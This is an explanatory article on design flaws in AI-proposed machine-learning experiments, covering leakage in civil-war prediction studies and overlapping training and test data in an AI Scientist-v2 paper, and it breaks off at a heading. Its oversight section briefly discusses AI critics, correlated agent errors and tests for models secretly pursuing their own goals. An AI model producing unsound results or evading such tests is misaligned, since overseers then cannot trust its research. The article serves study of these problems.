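# Design flaws in AI-proposed experiments that only a redesigned experiment can expose

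## What a design flaw is, and why repeating the experiment does not reveal it

An experiment in machine learning is usually a comparison. A researcher trains two models in different ways, tests both on the same questions and reports which one scored higher. Some AI scientist systems (software built on language models that takes a research task from idea to written paper) now do all of this work. In other cases, an AI system suggests the comparison and people carry it out. An experiment is AI-proposed if an AI system chose its question, comparison, data or measure, regardless of who ran it.

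A design flaw is a fault in those choices. Even when the code does exactly what its author meant, the experiment can fail to support its claim because of a problem with the comparison, the data or the measure. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry that an AI agent may implement a method, run the training jobs and report the results without recognising that the experiment does not give the evidence its claim needs.

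### One small experiment and four ways it can mislead

Suppose a company wants a model that identifies urgent customer messages. An AI agent proposes a new training method and compares it with the company's current one. It reports that the new method gets 84% of messages right and the current one 81%, and concludes that the new method is better.

To get those figures, the agent split the labelled messages into three sets. It trained the models on the training set and used the validation set to choose between versions of a model, such as one trained for an hour and one trained for three. It kept the test set apart until the end, so that the final score would estimate how well a model does on messages that played no part in building it. (When data is scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat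 until each part has been the test set once, and average the scores.) The test set had 1,000 messages, so 84% and 81% mean 840 and 810 correct answers, and the claim rests on that difference of 30.

Suppose the agent tried forty combinations of settings for the new method, kept the one that did best on the validation set, and ran the old method once with the software's default settings. The old method is the baseline, which the agent compares its idea against, and here it is a weak one. It might also have reached 84% if the agent had tried forty combinations for it.

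Or suppose the tuning was fair, but the agent trained the new method on 50,000 messages and the old one on 30,000. The difference in training data is a confound, a second difference between the two conditions that could itself explain the result. The new method may have done better because it is a better method, or because any method does better with 20,000 more examples.

A third possibility is leakage, where a model gets information in training or selection that it would not have in the situation the claim is about. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 test messages are also in the training set, because customers sent them twice and the agent did not remove duplicates before splitting the data. The new method memorises its training examples more thoroughly, so it gets all 150 right, while the old method gets 120. Each method gets 690 of the other 850 messages right, so the new method's lead of 30 comes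 entirely from the duplicates.

Finally, accuracy may be the wrong measure. If only 190 of the 1,000 messages are urgent, a program that marks every message "not urgent" is right 81% of the time but useless. Suppose the old method finds 150 of the urgent messages and raises 150 false alarms, for 810 correct answers, while the new method finds 40 and raises 10 false alarms, for 840. The new method is more accurate, but a company would keep the old one because it misses only 40 urgent messages and the new one misses 150.

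Researchers often report the AUC for problems like this. Most models give each message a score, and someone then picks the cut-off above which a message counts as urgent. The AUC compares every urgent message with every non-urgent one, which gives 190 × 810 = 153,900 pairs. It is the share of pairs in which the urgent message has the higher score, with ties counting half. This equals the chance that the model ranks a random urgent message above a random non-urgent one. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program that treats every message alike has an AUC of 0.5, even though its accuracy is 81%.

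These faults are ordinary. Ebadian and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of flaw, including unfair comparisons, confounded comparisons, data leakage and measures that do not match the claim. For their benchmark, they reconstructed experiment plans from published papers and planted single flaws in them. The median edit changed 2% of a plan of about 1,050 words. That is roughly twenty words, enough to give one method a tuning run but not the other.

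### Why the same numbers come back

By contrast, if the agent's script had a coding error that marked correct answers wrong whenever they ended in a space, a colleague could expose it with a one-line test that has a known answer. Anyone who doubted the colleague could run the same test without knowing anything about customer messages or training methods.

No test against a specification can show that an experiment's comparison was unfair. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) contrasts scientific claims with programs. A programming agent can run each candidate program against a specification and discard the ones that fail, but a scientific claim needs experiments, controls and replications that would come out differently if the claim were false. Further analysis of the same data does not supply them.

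In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, the other to find no such link, and both had to make defensible statistical choices. The first agent estimated that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), while the second estimated practically no difference (p = 0.855). The second agent's margin of error, in the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Still, a reader could conclude from the first analysis that there is a link and from the second that there is no evidence of one, and rerunning either analysis would only have reproduced its original result.

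The same is true of the company's experiment. An exact repeat runs the same code on the same data. The code includes a seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. If the seed stays the same, the repeat should return 84 and 81 again. Changing it may move the figures to 83.6 and 81.3, which is a useful check because a lead can be smaller than the variation between seeds. But either way, the duplicates are still in the training set and the old method is still untuned.

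The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes that rerunning code that contains an undetected error may produce the same wrong result. Vadaliya, an engineer and peer reviewer, observes in the opinion piece *Nine ways a paper tells you it won't reproduce* that results affected by leakage often reproduce in the narrow sense, because rerunning the code gives the same inflated number.

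The word "reproducible" can obscure a design flaw because people use it in two senses. The National Academies use it to mean getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call that computational reproducibility. They count a finding as reproducible only if its code and data are available and the researchers analysed the data correctly. The 84/81 result can meet the first standard and fail the second, and someone has to examine the analysis to find out, because rerunning it will not reveal the failure. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related distinction between getting similar values from a new implementation of a method and reaching similar conclusions from a different experimental setup.

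AI scientist systems often fail to meet even the narrow standard of making a run reproducible. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% released code but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The released code may also omit settings that an agent tried and discarded.

### Four degrees of running again

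If an exact repeat is no help, how much must someone run again? That depends on the flaw, and the cost varies enormously.

The easiest step beyond an exact repeat is rescoring, which means computing a new measure on saved predictions, or using only a subset of the test items, without retraining. If the agent kept its answers to the 1,000 messages, anyone can count how many urgent ones each method found. Computing the AUC also requires the scores behind the answers, which agents do not always save. Rescoring can also correct for the duplicates. Without the 150 leaked messages, the methods are level at 81.2%.

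A corrected rerun means training and testing the same methods again with one error removed. The weak baseline needs a rerun in which the old method gets its forty settings. Some forms of leakage also need a corrected rerun. Kapoor and Narayanan's list of mistakes includes filling in missing values, or choosing which features a model may use, on the entire dataset before splitting it. Information from the test set then affects the whole procedure, so there may be no clean subset left to rescore.

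A redesigned experiment has conditions, controls or data that the original lacked. Resolving the confound requires at least training the old method on 50,000 messages. Training the new method on 30,000 as well is better, because the four results together show the effects of the extra data and of the method, and whether the method helps only when data are plentiful. In other cases the redesign needs new data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did not generalise to images from another, which retesting them on the first hospital's images would not have shown.

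The line between a corrected rerun and a redesigned experiment is not sharp, and the extra run on 50,000 messages could be called just a correction. The practical difference is whether the original plan already determines what to run or someone has to think up a new comparison. Vadaliya uses only two classes: cosmetic faults, which an author can repair by editing the manuscript or depositing something that already exists, and structural faults, which require running the study again. Leakage and weak baselines both count as structural. This rule is sound for an author planning a paper but too coarse for a judge deciding what to ask for. For example, the duplicates above were a leak, yet a recount was enough to show their effect.

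### A real flaw can leave the conclusion standing

Every fault in the example so far has been fatal because the example was built that way. In a variant with one number changed, 150 test messages again leaked into training, but both methods memorised them perfectly.

| | New method | Old method |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score, all 1,000 messages | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| Only the new method memorised all 150: score on the other 850 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
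| Both methods memorised all 150: score on the other 850 | 81.2% | 77.6% |

In the last row, both reported scores were too high, and the new method's lead grows from 3 points to 3.5 once the leak is removed. A critic (a person or AI system that points out faults in a piece of work to whoever must judge it) could correctly make the same complaint in both cases, that 150 test messages are in the training data. But once the leak is removed, the agent's conclusion no longer holds in one case and is slightly stronger in the other.

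We can ask whether a suspected design flaw exists and whether it changes the conclusion. A careful reader can often answer the first question from the plan, the code or the data files. Answering the second usually requires one of the degrees of running again, and people who have just found a flaw tend to skip it. This is partly excusable, because a serious flaw is reason enough to say that an experiment does not support its claim, and whoever makes the claim is responsible for fixing the experiment. But an unsupported claim can still be true, since the old method with forty tries might still get 81%.

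### What a critic can and cannot hand over

The gap between the two questions matters for AI oversight because one long-standing plan is to have AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents argue before a human judge and attack each other's answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who had these critiques found about 50% more flaws. A key assumption, they write, is that judging the help is easier than judging the work itself, just as verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

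For summaries that is plausible. One critique in their paper objects that a summary should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game, and a reader can check this against the story. With the confound, a reader can confirm from the code in a minute that the agent trained the new method on 20,000 more messages, but not that the extra messages are why it won. The evidence needed to settle that does not exist yet, because nobody has trained the old method on the larger set. Irving and colleagues mention an extreme case in which two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads because no one ever reveals the coin.

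Research on AI advice in general suggests that this is a serious handicap. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves people's decisions to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation, as when a program draws the path through a maze and a person traces it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar idea in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 AI-written sentences, some of them factually wrong. An AI checker alone judged 87.7% correctly. When people took over the sentences on which the checker was least confident, and saw the search results and quotations it had found but not its verdict, accuracy over the whole set rose to 91.3%. Showing people the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Even the evidence stopped helping as people gained practice, so showing it is not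 a permanent fix. Fact-checking is also easier than checking for a confound, because the evidence was already on the web, while getting evidence about a suspected confound requires a training run.

Recent papers on AI research agents describe the same difficulty. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) calls verification the central unresolved problem for autonomous research systems and notes that generated code may run successfully but implement the wrong algorithm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports gains from AI agents on safety problems, but limits the finding to tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that it may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

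In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on what is correct in crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, but not in fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a result implies. They expect AI agents' mistakes on fuzzy tasks to be harder to catch than human ones, partly because training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper supports this with argument, not measurement. In its example, an agent writes a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test may learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might never think to look. Anyone can see the file name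 once a critic points it out, but to find out whether it changed the model's behaviour, someone has to rename the file and run the test again.

That rerun takes little effort, and Fa and Culjak think that if agents can produce analyses with almost no effort, they can produce attempted refutations just as easily, so authors should have to supply them. This seems right for rescoring. It is less convincing when the check requires training a model again, since an agent may write the script in seconds but the training still takes just as long. Someone also has to think of the check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with shared weights and training data will tend to make correlated mistakes, and an AI critic may well overlook the same missing control that the AI researcher did.

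## Leakage in four studies of civil war prediction, and what correcting it showed

Between 2016 and 2019, political scientists published four studies claiming that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars better than older statistical ones. No AI system proposed any part of these studies, but they are still useful for judging AI-proposed experiments because two computer scientists at Princeton later found leakage in all four and retrained the models without it. This corrected rerun showed both whether the flaw existed and whether it changed the conclusion.

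The usual task is to predict, for each country and year, whether a civil war will begin, using facts such as the country's GDP and whether it is a democracy. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, which gives each input one weight, adds up the weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs. AdaBoost also combines trees, but builds them one after another, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) reported that a random forest did far better than three versions of logistic regression on data held back from training.

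For *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the preprint of their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) searched for work on civil war prediction from January 2016 to May 2021 and found 124 papers. Fifteen of these focused on predicting civil war and separated training from test data, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan read the text and code of all 12 and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

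The other eight papers have not been shown to be free of errors. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) explain in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, the first version of their study, that they ran the code for only one of the papers in which they saw no error. They did run it for the four with errors. For three of these, an exact repeat gave almost the same figures as published. For the fourth, by Muchlinski and colleagues, some scores changed (one logistic regression went from 0.69 to 0.78), but the models ranked in the same order. All four papers would therefore have passed a journal check that only repeated the published analysis.

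### How filling in gaps carried the answer into the test set

Records about countries have many gaps, which researchers often fill by imputation, estimating missing values from the values that are present. Muchlinski and colleagues trained their model on a dataset that Hegre and Sambanis published in 2006 and tested it on a separate set of their own. Over 95% of the test set's values were missing, which the paper does not report, and 70 of the model's 90 inputs had no test values at all. The team filled the gaps by running one imputation over the training and test data together, and the program included the outcome, war or peace, among the columns it used to estimate missing values.

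An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. The only input is agricultural exports as a share of GDP, which is recorded for four training rows and missing for four test rows. In this simplified version, joint imputation fills each blank with the average of the training rows that have the same outcome, while separate imputation uses the average of all the training rows.

| Row | Outcome | Exports as recorded (%) | After joint imputation | After separate imputation |
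|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | war | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Training B | war | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Training C | peace | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Training D | peace | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Test E | war | missing | 16 | 13 |
| Test F | war | missing | 16 | 13 |
| Test G | peace | missing | 10 | 13 |
| Test H | peace | missing | 10 | 13 |

In the training rows, exports modestly predict war. The war row has the higher figure in three of the four possible pairings of a war row with a peace row, so a model would learn that higher exports mean a higher risk. On the jointly imputed test set, that model ranks both wars above both peaceful rows and gets a perfect AUC of 1.0, even though nobody recorded exports for any of those rows. This happens because the imputed values, 16 and 10, encode the outcomes. With separate imputation, exports give the model no information about the test outcomes, and its AUC is 0.5.

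Kapoor and Narayanan ran a larger simulation along these lines, with 1,000 war rows, 1,000 peace rows and one input that was on average one standard deviation higher in the war rows. No rule can get more than about 69% of such rows right. They deleted between none and 95% of the input values, then used the program that Muchlinski and colleagues had used to impute the training and test data together. They measured a random forest's accuracy on the result and repeated the process 100 times. Accuracy rose as more of the data went missing. Deleting data should make prediction harder, so the extra accuracy must have come from the imputation.

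The leak also favoured the forests over logistic regression. In the real export figures, war and peace rows overlapped considerably, but in the values that imputation added to the training data they did not overlap at all, and the peace rows bunched in a narrow range. A similar bunch appeared in the test set. A decision tree can isolate a narrow range by testing whether a value is above one number and below another. Logistic regression can only raise or lower its prediction steadily as the input grows, so it gains less from this kind of pattern. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is why the errors turned up in exactly the papers where complex models won. If they are right, such errors also tend to bias a field's comparisons of simple and complex models in favour of the complex ones.

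### A harmless dataset that became a leak

*Do the robot* (Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017) and Wang's (2018) comment on the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues also reported that complex models did much better. Both used the version of the Hegre and Sambanis data that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, with missing values filled in.

Muchlinski and colleagues had used that dataset only for training. Imputing it as a whole caused no leakage in their study, because the test rows were not in it. Their leak came from a second imputation that included the test rows. The two later studies split the imputed dataset into training and test portions, which caused leakage because the test portion then contained values estimated partly from those rows' own outcomes. Someone checking the later studies would need to know how the dataset was imputed as well as how it was split.

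Wang had set out to correct errors in the original code, and Neunhoeffer and Sternberg published a separate critique. Muchlinski and colleagues replied to both with revised code. Neither critique had mentioned the joint imputation, although the critics were looking for mistakes and had access to the code, and it is still in the revised version. Two further papers appeared to confirm the original finding but used the same imputed data. Four papers had errors, and in three of them the errors trace back to one group's imputation.

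### Inputs that already contain the outcome

The fourth paper has a different flaw. *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees* (2019) is mainly about court rulings and uses civil war as an extra example. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen gave their models every column of a dataset built by Fearon and Laitin except the one to predict. Several of the remaining columns held the same information as the missing one, which a forecaster would not have in advance. Three counted the civil wars in progress according to other researchers' lists, and another gave the estimated duration of a war, which is blank unless a war began.

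Other columns, such as population and GDP, are legitimate predictors if they are measured before the year being predicted. A war can reduce both in the year it happens, so same-year values partly reflect its effects. Fearon and Laitin had used the previous year's values to avoid this. Kapoor and Narayanan did the same in their correction and also removed the columns that simply recorded wars.

### The scores before and after

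The table shows how the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each study performed before and after correction. Kaufman and colleagues measured accuracy, so their figures are not comparable with the other studies' AUCs.

| Study | Measure | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
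| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | accuracy | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

In the first two studies, the logistic regressions outperform the complex models once the leakage is corrected. In Wang's, the complex model's lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regressions were also at a disadvantage, because researchers had built them to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction.

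One comparison did survive. Colaresi and Mahmood also claimed that their random forest improved on the earlier one by Muchlinski and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.89. After correction the scores are 0.75 and 0.73, so the lead is still 0.02. The same leak that overturned the comparison with logistic regression made no visible difference to the comparison between two forests, which had presumably benefited from it equally. (The test set had only 29 war onsets and the paper reports no significance test, so a lead of 0.02 was weak evidence to begin with.)

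In the fourth study, removing the leak barely changed the gap between AdaBoost and logistic regression, which was only 0.3 percentage points in the original and is about 0.2 after correction. Comparing the models with a better simple baseline weakens the claim more. Kaufman and colleagues used a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. But they were predicting whether a war was under way, and wars tend to last. Kapoor and Narayanan added a rule that repeats last year's outcome, and it is right 97.5% of the time, at least as often as any of the corrected models.

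### What the corrected rerun involved

To remove the leak from the AUC studies, Kapoor and Narayanan went back to the Hegre and Sambanis data as it was before imputation. Muchlinski and colleagues had not released their imputation code, even though their materials counted as complete, and it remains unexplained why 777 rows with no recorded outcome in the original data are marked "peace" in the imputed version. For Colaresi and Mahmood's study and Wang's, Kapoor and Narayanan imputed the training and test data separately with the original program and retrained the models, which for Wang's study they had to do within every fold of the cross-validation.

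The original imputation program could not handle the test set of Muchlinski and colleagues, because it needs at least one recorded value for each input and 70 inputs had none. Kapoor and Narayanan switched to another program that learns from the training data and then fills in the test rows. This program has its own faults, and can give a country different amounts of rough terrain in different years. The drop from 0.94 to 0.64 therefore reflects the change of program as well as the removal of the leak, although the simulation makes it likely that the leak accounts for most of it. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a test set with 95% of its values missing is not a good one, even with the imputation corrected. Because that set has 19 onsets, the corrected scores of 0.64 and 0.68 are better evidence that the original claim lacks support than that logistic regression is superior.

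Kapoor and Narayanan then checked whether other choices could explain the results. Wang's study and that of Kaufman and colleagues had used cross-validation, which mixes the years, so a model may be trained on the 1990s and tested on the 1970s. The main corrections keep this arrangement so that the old and new scores cover the same wars. Kapoor and Narayanan also trained Wang's models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones. AdaBoost scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression 0.80, so the complex models lost the 0.01 lead they had kept after the main correction. For Kaufman and colleagues, they separately changed the split, the treatment of missing values and the cut-off for predicting war. None of these changes let a model beat simply predicting the same outcome as the year before.

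Correcting the studies was possible because the data were small and already existed, so nobody had to wait for new data or pay for a large training run. Most of the work was reading other people's code closely enough to know what to correct.

### Whether a reader could have seen it

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2021 that neither reading the papers nor rerunning the code to confirm its output would have exposed any of the leaks, so someone had to read the code itself. The 2022 preprint repeats that no one could have caught the errors from the papers, but the main text of the 2023 journal version omits that sentence.

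The claim holds up well for the joint imputation. The paper did not mention how much of its test data was missing, and two sets of critics overlooked the problem even with the code. The claim is too strong for the mixing of years, which Kapoor and Narayanan also class as leakage, though they note that how much harm it does in practice is disputed. Wang reported using cross-validation, and a reader who knows that each row is a country in a given year can work out the consequence. The scores were also grounds for suspicion. AUCs well above 0.9 for the onset of civil war look implausible to Kapoor and Narayanan, given how poorly models predict other social outcomes. But a reader can't tell from a high score where the flaw is, or even whether there is one, since a real breakthrough would also have produced a high score.

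Their remedy is the model info sheet, a form on which researchers explain why their results are free of leakage. The journal version has 21 questions, which support three arguments. Each argument covers some of the eight types of leakage on their list.

| What the researcher must argue | Types of leakage this covers |
|---|---|
| Training and test data stay apart at every step | Having no test set; preprocessing both sets together; choosing inputs with the test data included; duplicates in both sets |
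| Every input is legitimate | Inputs that stand in for the outcome, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| The test data match the situation the claim is about | Test data from before the training data; related rows in both sets, such as two samples from one patient; unrepresentative test data, such as an autism study without the borderline cases |

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the sheet would have detected the leakage in all four civil war papers. They reached this conclusion by matching its questions to errors they had already found. A question about how the researchers kept the test data separate during preprocessing covers joint imputation, and a requirement to justify every input covers the columns that count wars. The questions are the right ones, but whether they would have exposed the errors also depends on how the researchers would have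 answered.

Muchlinski and colleagues left the joint imputation in their revised code, so they probably saw nothing wrong with it and would have described it openly. A reviewer who knew the rule could then have objected. The sheet is less certain to have caught the leak in the studies by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang, who received a file with the gaps already filled. They could truthfully have written that they had done no imputation themselves, so the sheet would have caught the leak only if they had also asked where the file came from.

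Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nobody can verify the sheet's answers without the code and data, and that a false answer may reassure reviewers who would otherwise have kept looking. They also concede that subtle leaks may still get through in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much machine learning. They defend the sheet as a compromise, since reviewers rarely have time to go through code (one of the 12 papers came with over 10,000 lines). Even a perfectly completed sheet could have shown a reviewer only that Colaresi and Mahmood's test data were contaminated, not that one of their comparisons would collapse and the other would stay at 0.02.

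### Eleven wars are too few

Another of the 12 papers had only 11 onsets of civil war in its test set of 15,744 rows, a problem that neither correcting the code nor retraining could solve. *Forecasting Civil Wars* (Blair and Sambanis, 2020) proposed a model whose inputs came from theories of how conflicts escalate. The model reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the best of the other models in the comparison.

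The AUC compares every onset with every peaceful row, so each of the 11 onsets accounts for one eleventh of the score. Moving a single war from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.09, three times the lead that Blair and Sambanis reported.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew many new test sets at random from the rows of the original and scored the model on each. The 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95. When they compared the model directly with the four competing models, the p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.34, so none of the differences was statistically significant. Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, because bootstrapping treats rows as independent, and rows for neighbouring countries or successive periods are not.

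Rescoring did undermine the reported lead. An AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of wars a model correctly predicts against its false-alarm rate, as the cut-off for predicting war varies. With 11 wars, the curve rises in at most 11 steps. Blair and Sambanis had measured the area under a smoothed version, which changed AUCs by as much as 0.05. When Kapoor and Narayanan used the original stepped curve, the lead disappeared. Beger, Morgan and Ward had independently raised the same point, and Blair and Sambanis published a rebuttal.

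But 11 wars are too few to establish whether the escalation model has a lead over its rivals. It may be better, but further analysis of the same data can't settle the question. Intervals of this kind shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving this one would take about 44 onsets. The additional ones would have to come from other periods or from future wars. Few researchers in this field check for this problem, and nine of the 12 papers had no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons.

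### How common leakage is, and what the counts leave out

Leakage also occurs in many fields outside civil war research. The 2022 preprint collected 20 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. The reviews found errors in 329 papers across 17 fields, and leakage appeared in every field. The journal version, published a year later, included 22 reviews and again covered 17 fields, but it counted only 294 affected papers. It described them as affected by "leakage" rather than "errors", which suggests a stricter count.

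Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024, and it still carried that date in July 2026. Some entries are smaller than they were in the preprint, which counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the list counts 16. A single review of research on predicting court decisions accounts for 156 of the 648 papers.

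Kapoor and Narayanan present these totals as a lower bound. They gathered whatever reviews of leakage they could find, under the different names fields use for it, so the totals don't measure how common leakage is. Most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code, so they would have missed errors like the ones in civil war prediction.

The totals are also weak evidence of how many conclusions were wrong. Most of the reviewers found a flaw but did not rerun the analysis with it corrected, so, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, the original claims might still hold in a weaker form. For most of the 648 papers, nobody has done that rerun.

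## Overlapping training and test data in a peer-reviewed paper written by an AI system

In 2025, a paper written entirely by an AI system passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. The system's developers then found that the paper's test data overlapped with its training data. The paper, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), proposes a training method and reports that it doesn't help. The overlap may have hidden an improvement, whereas leakage in the civil war studies made complex models look better than they were.

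The system is The AI Scientist-v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic collaborators. Its developers, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), gave it the theme of "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The system produced about forty ideas. The developers chose three, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each, without editing the code or the text. The hypothesis, the data and the measure all came from the system.

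### The hypothesis and the experiment

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who understands 3+5 and 2+4 can also work out 3+4. The AI Scientist hypothesised that a neural network would get better at this if training discouraged abrupt changes in its internal state as it processes its input.

It tested the idea on LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of it, called the hidden state. The task was arithmetic. Given an expression such as "3+4" or "7*2", the model had to output the result, and an answer within 0.5 of the right number counted as correct. Training minimised this quantity:

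total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty is the average squared distance between successive hidden states. For "3+4", which has three symbols, it averages two squared distances, one between the states after "3" and "+" and one between the states after "+" and "4". λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives the baseline.

According to the paper, the training set had 1,000 random expressions and the test set had 200 "not seen during training", including new combinations of numbers and operators. The baseline got about 84% of them right. Raising λ made the penalty smaller, as intended, but accuracy did not rise and sometimes fell. Accuracy also fell when the data included more operators, with or without the penalty. The paper concludes that this kind of penalty may not be enough to produce compositional generalisation.

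### What the reviewers saw and missed

Three reviewers scored the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of the 43 submissions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, so the workshop was not very selective. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers skipped the final meta-review, which could in theory have rejected the submission, because the developers had agreed in advance to withdraw any accepted paper.

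Two of the three reviewers allowed the developers to publish their reviews. One gave the paper a 7 and praised the baseline and the comparisons with it, but asked why the penalty should encourage compositionality and whether other architectures would behave differently. The other asked for more tasks and reported low confidence in their assessment. Neither review mentions that test expressions might also be in the training set, and the developers' summary of all three reviews doesn't either.

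Idle Words' *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists* (2025), a blog post by a researcher, is much harsher and gives the paper 2 out of 10, but it also misses the overlap between training and test data. It objects to the paper's idea rather than its data. A hidden state that never changed would satisfy the penalty perfectly without depending on the input at all, so the penalty does not by itself favour compositional representations. This is a good objection, and anyone can check it against the formula without running anything.

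A reader could have suspected the overlap from the paper alone. Its examples have two digits and one operator, and ten digits with four operators allow only 400 such expressions. If all the expressions had this form, a training set of 1,000 would contain many repeats and leave few unused expressions for a test set. But according to the paper, the test set also had "increased operator complexity", which suggests longer expressions, so the developers had to check the code to be sure.

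### Counting the overlap

The function that generates the data makes each expression by joining two random numbers from 1 to 9 with an operator. Nothing in it prevents the same expression from appearing in both the training and test sets. Yamada and colleagues point out that there are only 81 possible expressions for each operator. When they generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication, drawing 1,000 training and 200 test expressions each time, an average of about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

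That is enough to prove the flaw exists without training a model. The system routinely repeats its experiments with new seeds, but here a new seed only draws different expressions from the same small pool.

The 57% is probably too low, though. Two operators allow 162 possible expressions, and the chance that 1,000 random draws all miss a particular one is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%. Almost every test item should therefore have a copy in the training set. The developers probably counted each shared expression once, however often it occurred in the test set. 200 random draws from 162 expressions produce about 115 different ones, and 115 divided by 200 is about 57%.

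| Operators in use | Possible expressions | Expected share of test items also in training | Different shared expressions, divided by 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 162 | 99.8% | 57% |
| Four | 324 | 95% | 71% |

These figures are calculated from the published function; the developers do not report them. If they are right, the baseline's 84% mostly measures how well a small network had learned its training data, and is weak evidence of how it would perform on new expressions.

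### How the overlap could hide an improvement

Take the reported 57% at face value for a moment, and suppose that both methods do equally well on the repeated items. Suppose also that the penalty really does help, so that accuracy on new items is d points higher with it than without it. Only 43% of the test items can show this, so the measured difference is

0.57 × 0 + 0.43 × d = 0.43d

A true gain of 10 points would appear as 4.3 points. With 200 test items and scores near 84%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 3.7 points, so a researcher could easily dismiss a 4.3-point lead as noise. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has published separate scores for repeated and new items.

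Assuming equal performance on repeated items also understates the problem. A penalty of this type (a regulariser) is meant to improve performance on new data, but it often makes a model fit its training data slightly worse. The paper reports that training loss rose slightly with λ. Suppose the penalty lowers the score on repeated items by 8 points and raises it on new ones by 10. The measured difference is then 0.57 × (−8) + 0.43 × 10, or about −0.3 points, so a method that works as intended appears to do nothing. If 99.8% of the items are repeats, a gain of 10 points on new items adds 0.02 points to the score, far less than a single test item contributes.

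The penalty may still be useless, as the objection about constant hidden states suggests, but the experiment had almost no chance of showing that it was useful. Some of the observations still support narrower conclusions. If accuracy fell at high λ on items the models had already seen, that is evidence that the penalty interferes with learning.

The result about operators needs a similar correction. In the published function, "more operators" means a larger set to choose from, and each expression still contains only one operator. The paper reports that training loss rose as operators were added. The models had more trouble learning the larger set of expressions, which could explain the lower accuracy without any failure to generalise.

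The AI system's developers write that the overlap between training and test data could significantly affect the reliability of the results, but they still call the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for a workshop. Their formal review rates its soundness as good and lists four weaknesses, which do not include the overlap. They describe the overlap in a separate review of the code.

### Three ways to repair the experiment

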